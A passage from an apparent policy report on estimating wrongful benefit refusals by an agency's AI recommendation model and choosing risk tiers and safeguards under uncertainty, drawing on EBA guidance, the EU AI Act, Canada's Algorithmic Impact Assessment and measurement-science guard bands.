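
| Method | Range | Chance of more than 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
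| Simulation with independent inputs | 480 to 1,940 | 1.8% |
| Simulation with shift and miss rate linked | 390 to 2,160 | 6.2% |
| Stacking | 260 to 2,520 | Not defined |

If the inputs are linked, assuming independence makes the range too narrow and understates the probability of a very bad result even more. In this example, the link more than triples the chance of exceeding 2,000 wrongful refusals and raises the average slightly, to 1,150. The linked simulation still gives a narrower range than stacking because a recession doesn't affect whether the original test sample happened to contain too few errors.

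The table assumes the strongest possible link, and the real one is probably weaker. An agency that doesn't know how strong the real link is can run the simulation both ways and report the wider range.

Simulation can also make guesses look like measurements. The agency has no evidence for its assumption that a miss rate of 55% is as likely as one of 25%. If it assumed instead that 20% was most likely and that higher values became steadily less likely up to 60%, the average in the independent version would fall from 1,100 to about 920. The agency should therefore publish its distributions with the results. If it has no good reason to prefer one distribution to another, reporting the stacked range is more honest, provided readers know that the range has no probability attached.

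### Reporting a source without a number

Some sources of uncertainty don't have even a rough range. The agency may know that its payroll feed could fail, for example, without knowing how often it would fail or how many applications a failure would affect. Leaving these failures out of the calculation has the same effect as assuming that they never happen.

The EBA requires banks to document every deficiency they have identified, including errors and uncertainties, and the parts of the model each may affect. It also expects a margin for any deficiency a bank has not corrected, so its guidelines don't really show how to handle a source that nobody can quantify. The agency could still start from the documentation requirement by listing the payroll feed next to its range, marking it "not estimated", and stating that the error rate would rise if the feed failed and that the miss rate might rise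 too.

The entry can also show what would happen under a stated condition. If a failure caused the model to wrongly recommend refusal for an extra 1,000 entitled applicants, the agency would wrongly refuse 200 more people at a miss rate of 20% and 600 more at 60%. These figures show whether the missing source is large enough to matter, though they do not predict a failure. The entry should also name the evidence needed to produce an estimate, such as a log of past failures.

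### The objection that margins pile up

Critics of such margins worry that cautious choices at each step compound into a meaningless total. If four teams each added 30% to their part of the agency's estimate, it would almost triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9), from 400 wrongful refusals to about 1,140, without anyone having decided that this much caution was right.

Double counting makes the problem worse. In the recession example, the extra complex applications raised the officers' miss rate from 20% to about 26%. The agency's range of 20% to 60% already covers that increase, so adding a separate margin for it would count the increase twice.

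The EBA shares some of these concerns. Its guidelines tell banks to keep excessive adjustments from distorting their estimates. In a discussion paper, *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026), it acknowledges that the effort of quantifying categories A and B may be out of proportion to the risk. It suggests an optional fallback for cases where quantifying the components of these margins is complex or risks double counting. For category C, it suggests more standardisation, because banks use very different methods, some of which produce overly conservative results for loans that rarely default. The EBA describes these ideas as preliminary.

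Banks welcomed the aim of simplification but were wary of the details. The European Banking Federation (2026) wants any fallback to be prudent but not punitive, and warns that excessively conservative values would in practice become minimum requirements. The German Banking Industry Committee, in its *Comments* on the discussion paper (2026), raises a similar concern and suggests that small deficiencies should need no margin. It adds that standardising the margin might count as a material change to a bank's model under current rules.

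Ignoring deficiencies below a set threshold would save work, but their effects can add up. If the agency ignored 20 deficiencies that each caused ten wrongful refusals a year, it would leave out 200 refusals, equal to half its reported total. The threshold should therefore also limit the combined effect of everything left out.

The best reply to the objection is to keep the margins separate and publish them alongside the best estimate. The agency can use the separate margins to decide what to test next, which it cannot do from the combined upper limit of 2,520 alone. It could test 5,000 more applications from 100 new offices, which would narrow the combined range only slightly, from 260–2,520 to about 300–2,410. Or it could run a much smaller test by planting 200 errors among its officers' cases. If the officers missed 25% of them, with an interval of 19% to 31%, the combined range would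 narrow by more than half, to about 250–1,300, as long as the planted errors resembled the real ones.

A single fallback margin would hide this difference, though it could still be useful where measurement is impractical. Its size would affect whether anyone measured the real value. If the agency could assume an 80% catch rate without testing its officers, it would have little reason to test them. If it had to assume a catch rate of zero until it had evidence, as the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice implies, the top of its range would be 4,200 wrongful refusals, and even a modest test could lower that figure.

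## Assigning a risk tier when the estimate is uncertain

A risk tier is a category of risk that determines which safeguards a system must have. The agency has to choose one tier for its model, although its evidence allows for anything from 260 to 2,520 wrongful refusals a year. Suppose it has set these limits:

| Tier | Wrongful refusals a year | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 500 | Officers review every recommendation |
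| 2 | 500 to 1,500 | The agency also runs planted-error tests and blind second reviews of 1,000 recommended refusals a year |
| 3 | More than 1,500 | A second officer also decides every recommended refusal from the documents |

The reported figure of 400 falls in Tier 1, but its uncertainty band spans all three tiers. At 20 minutes a case, the second decisions required in Tier 3 would take 7,000 hours a year, compared with about 330 hours for the blind reviews in Tier 2.

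### How the EU and Canada set tiers

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two routes to high-risk status. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party safety assessment under certain EU laws. It is also normally high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to avoid high-risk status if the marketing promotes a high-risk use.

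Freshfields, a law firm, lists access to benefits and credit among the high-risk areas in the draft. The agency's model would therefore be high-risk whether it led to 40 wrongful refusals a year or 4,000. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, a provider that uses this exemption must document its assessment and be listed in a public database. The exemption depends on what the system does, not on its measured error rate, and a model that recommends refusals would be unlikely to qualify.

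Human review doesn't change the classification either. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that human involvement does not alter a system's intended purpose. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that classification under the Act also doesn't depend on whether a system's design makes automation bias more likely. Leaving these factors out is reasonable because providers classify systems before anyone has measured how often reviewers catch errors, but it means a weak review process cannot put a system in a higher category.

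Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment comes closer to measuring risk. According to the Government of Canada, a department answers 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, about topics such as the data, whether the decision can be reversed, and how the system performs for different groups. A score of up to 25% puts the project at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that projects at Level II or above need a peer review.

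Another 41 questions cover measures that reduce risk. A department that earns at least 80% of the points on these questions can deduct 15% from its risk score. A project with 90 risk points (53%, Level III) would then drop to 76.5 points (45%, Level II).

Uncertainty can lower the Canadian impact level, which is the opposite of how a margin of conservatism works. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose a project would score 88 points (52%, Level III) with full information. If the department could not answer a question worth four of those points, the score would fall to 84 (just under 50%, Level II).

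Neither scheme therefore moves a system to a higher tier because its measured risk is uncertain. In the EU, uncertainty matters after classification, when the provider of a high-risk system must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. An organisation that wants its uncertainty band to determine its safeguards must set its own tiers in addition to the legal ones.

### Four rules for a band that crosses a limit

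The simplest rule is to use the central estimate, *R*:

> choose the tier that contains *R*

Measurement scientists call this simple acceptance. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an edition of the guide JCGM 106, warns that the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% when a measured value lies very close to a limit. Favourable assumptions can also earn a system a lower tier under this rule. The agency's estimate of 400 assumes no recession and a miss rate of 20%, which gives Tier 1. The simulation in the previous section allowed for a recession and a higher miss rate, and its average of 1,100 gives Tier 2.

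An agency can instead use the upper end of its band, *B*:

> choose the tier that contains *B*

This rule gives Tier 3, because *B* is 2,520. It protects applicants from errors the agency has failed to rule out and gives the agency a reason to measure them, but it ignores the rest of the band. A system with a range of 20 to 1,600 wrongful refusals would go into Tier 3, while one that almost certainly causes between 1,400 and 1,480 would go into Tier 2.

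A guard band sets a stricter limit for measured values than the limit for true values. If *T* is the real limit and *u* is the standard uncertainty of the estimate, the acceptance limit *A* is:

> *A* = *T* − *w*, where *w* = *r* × 2*u*

The multiplier *r* is often 1. In that case, if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the true value for a system that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. Requiring *R* to be below *T* − 2*u* is the same as requiring *R* + 2*u* to be below *T*, so this version is equivalent to an upper-bound rule. The two differ only if the agency uses one fixed width for every system, which would treat well-measured and poorly measured systems alike.

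In the simulation, the standard deviation is about 395, so *w* is about 790. The acceptance limit for Tier 2 is 1,500 − 790 = 710. The average of 1,100 exceeds it, so the model goes in Tier 3. The acceptance limit for Tier 1 would be negative, so no estimate this uncertain could qualify. The calculation treats *u* as known, although most of it comes from the agency's guess about the miss rate.

Guard bands always cause some unnecessary rejections. In one of OIML's examples, a factory makes 100 electrical resistors, of which ten are out of specification. Inspection with a narrow guard band rejects nine of those ten, but it also rejects seven sound resistors.

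A guard band can also work in the other direction. OIML describes a radar whose readings have a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, police should issue a ticket only when the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. It makes sense to guard in the driver's favour because the ticket is a penalty, and in the applicants' favour when a higher tier only adds checks.

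The fourth rule compares the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. If *p* is the probability that the true risk exceeds a limit, the lower tier has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(under), and the higher tier has one of (1 − *p*) × *C*(over). The higher tier is therefore cheaper when:

> *p* > *C*(over)/(*C*(over) + *C*(under))

If under-classification is four times as bad as over-classification, the agency should choose Tier 3 when the chance of more than 1,500 wrongful refusals is above 20%. In the simulation, that chance is 17% if the inputs are independent, but 28% if a recession also raises the miss rate. The tier therefore depends on whether the inputs are independent, which the agency has not tested.

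The choice of tier also depends on whose losses count. Gowling WLG, a law firm, lists fines, restricted market access and damage to reputation as the consequences of under-classifying a system. These losses fall on the provider and don't include an applicant's lost income, so an agency that counted only its own losses could choose too low a tier. If the agency used a fixed loss for under-classification, it would also count 1,501 wrongful refusals the same as 2,520.

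The planted-error test described earlier, in which officers missed 50 of 200 errors, would settle much of this disagreement by lowering the upper value to about 1,300:

| Rule | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 400, Tier 1 | 500, Tier 2 |
| Upper bound | 2,520, Tier 3 | 1,300, Tier 2 |
| Guard band | 1,100 against an acceptance limit of 710, Tier 3 | About 690 against an acceptance limit of 1,170, Tier 2 |
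| Expected cost | 17% or 28% chance of exceeding 1,500, Tier 2 or Tier 3 | Less than 0.1% chance of exceeding 1,500, Tier 2 |

All four rules now give Tier 2, though the central estimate is barely in that tier. If officers had missed 49 planted errors instead of 50, the central estimate would have been 490, which is in Tier 1. An upper-bound rule is the best choice before the test, because the other rules need a central value or a probability that the agency would partly have to invent. The choice of rule matters much less once the agency has measured its largest source of uncertainty.

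### Provisional tiers

The international standard ISO 10576 allows a two-stage conformity assessment, in which the second stage reduces the risk of a wrong decision, according to a summary in iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods*. The agency could similarly assign a provisional tier and confirm or change it after the planted-error test.

Suppose the test takes two months to prepare and run. Keeping the model in Tier 3 during that time would require about 1,170 hours of second decisions. Starting in Tier 2 would save those hours, but if the true rate were 2,520 a year, the agency would wrongly refuse about 420 people in those two months, more than the 250 that Tier 2 allows. The agency can weigh the hours against the wrongful refusals directly, and a short period in Tier 3 seems reasonable when a wrongful refusal can leave someone without an income.

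A provisional tier needs an expiry date and a stated consequence if the evidence is not available by then. If the agency did start in Tier 2, the model should move to Tier 3 automatically if the test is not finished when the two months end. Otherwise managers could keep the lower tier indefinitely by postponing the test.

The agency should also decide in advance how many tests it will run. With an upper error rate of 4.2%, the upper value stays below 1,500 if officers miss no more than 58 of 200 planted errors. If their true miss rate were 36%, slightly too high for Tier 2, they would have about a 2% chance of passing a single test and about an 11% chance of passing at least one of five. An agency that repeats the test should combine the results instead of using the most favourable one.

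### When to reassess

Most legal triggers for reassessment are changes to the system. Under the AI Act, a company can take on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. The European Commission's draft explains that systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply become subject to them only after a significant change in design, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without one. The Commission also reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it.

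A recession can raise the agency's error rate without any change in the model's design, so these triggers could miss it. Canada's rules are broader. The government requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule as well as after changes in a system's functions or scope, and suggests more frequent reviews where conditions change quickly or the impact level is high. Departments can change a project's level only by completing the assessment again.

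The agency could reassess its tier at least once a year, and sooner after any of these events:

- The supplier changes the model, or the agency starts using it for another benefit.
- The government changes the rules for the benefit, or the agency introduces a new form.
- Monitoring raises an alarm about the error rate.
- Officers have less time for each case than they had during the planted-error test.
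- The number of applications rises by more than 15%, which would push the upper value from 1,300 to above 1,500 even if both error rates stayed the same.

Frequent reassessment creates another problem if a system is close to a limit. Suppose officers' true miss rate stays at 29% and the agency tests them every year with 200 planted errors. They would miss 58 or fewer in about half of the years, so the model would move between Tier 2 and Tier 3 about every other year by chance alone. The agency would have to retrain staff and change their workloads each time.

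Using different limits for moving up and down reduces this switching between tiers. The agency could move the model up when the upper value exceeds 1,500, but move it back down only when the value is below 1,350, which requires officers to miss no more than 52 planted errors. The model would then change tiers in just over a quarter of years, but it would spend about 70% of years in Tier 3 instead of just under half. In the main example, the upper value is 1,300, so the model could leave its provisional Tier 3.

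### Separate tiers for small groups

If the agency sets limits on the total number of wrongful refusals, it can miss a serious problem in a small group. Disabled applicants under 25 submit 3,000 applications a year, so the agency would have to wrongly refuse one in six of them before this group alone reached the limit of 500. The agency therefore needs limits set as rates. Its limits of 500 and 1,500 are 0.5% and 1.5% of all applications. The same rates applied to this group give limits of 15 and 45 wrongful refusals a year.

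The upper bound on the group's error rate, from its 150 test cases, is 5.7%. The upper bound on the miss rate, from the planted-error test, is 31%. The upper estimate is therefore 53 wrongful refusals (3,000 × 0.057 × 0.31), even without an allowance for a recession. The group would be in Tier 3 while the model as a whole was in Tier 2.

Extra safeguards for a small group take little staff time. If the model recommends refusing 21% of the group's applications, as it does overall, a second officer would have to decide 630 cases a year, which would take about 210 hours. But the time increases if the agency defines many groups. If half of all applicants belonged to at least one group in Tier 3, the second decisions would take about 3,500 hours.

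These safeguards also require officers to know who belongs to the group. Where the disability question is optional, the agency can let any applicant request a second decision, though people who don't know they can ask will not benefit.

### The objection that small groups are always high-risk

An upper-bound rule can put a group in Tier 3 simply because it is small. With the agency's limits and a miss rate of 31%, a group needs at least 75 test cases to qualify for Tier 2 even if the model makes no errors on them. Critics could reasonably call this unfair, especially if the model works as well for the group as for everyone else.

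*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* takes the opposite approach, measuring unfairness by "significant excess", the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. If the interval for a gap includes zero, the excess is zero. Disabled applicants under 25 would therefore show no excess, because the interval for their error rate easily includes the overall rate of 2%. This measure makes sense for training a model, because correcting random differences can reduce accuracy. But it is unsuitable for choosing safeguards, because the smallest groups would almost never receive any, however badly the model performed for them.

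The objection is much stronger if Tier 3 means withdrawing the model from a group. If officers working without the model erred at the 10% rate used earlier, and equally often on entitled and ineligible applicants, they would wrongly refuse about 8% of all applications. That would be 240 people a year in this group, compared with an upper bound of 53 for the model with human review. Withdrawing the model because of its upper bound could therefore cause far more harm than keeping it.

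The human baseline is also uncertain, and the agency would have to measure it on the same kinds of cases. If officers working alone wrongly refused 12 of 150 test applications from the group (8%), the exact confidence interval would run from about 4% to 14%. The low end corresponds to about 125 wrongful refusals a year, more than twice the model's upper value of 53. That value excludes correct approvals that officers overturn, but if they overturned 1% of these, that would add only about 23 wrongful refusals. If the baseline were 1% instead of 8%, the comparison would no longer clearly favour the model.

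This suggests using different standards of evidence for different measures. The agency can add a second review whenever it cannot rule out serious harm, but it should have good evidence that officers do better without the model before withdrawing it from a group. A second review of refusals also preserves the benefits of the service for the group, because the model can still recommend approvals and the agency can keep paying existing claimants while it checks a proposed refusal.

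Collecting more data is the best long-term solution. If the agency tested 250 cases from the group instead of 150 and found five errors, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to about 4.6% and the upper value to 43 wrongful refusals, which is low enough for Tier 2. If the agency also made the same allowance for a recession as in the main estimate, it would need to test about 700 cases to qualify for Tier 2.

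EU law now lets organisations collect such data in more cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. A new Article 4a permits providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as health data, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also permits deployers such as the agency to do so, but does not require them to look for bias. The agency could impose that requirement on itself by making the group's move to a lower tier depend on the results of a bias check.

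An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An agency that wants to compare results over several years should therefore plan to keep anonymous totals for each group.

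Some groups will always be too small for a precise estimate. A group with 40 applications a year would take almost two years to supply 75 test cases, even if the agency tested every one. But the model would recommend refusing only about eight of the 40 applications each year, and a second officer could decide all eight in less than three hours.
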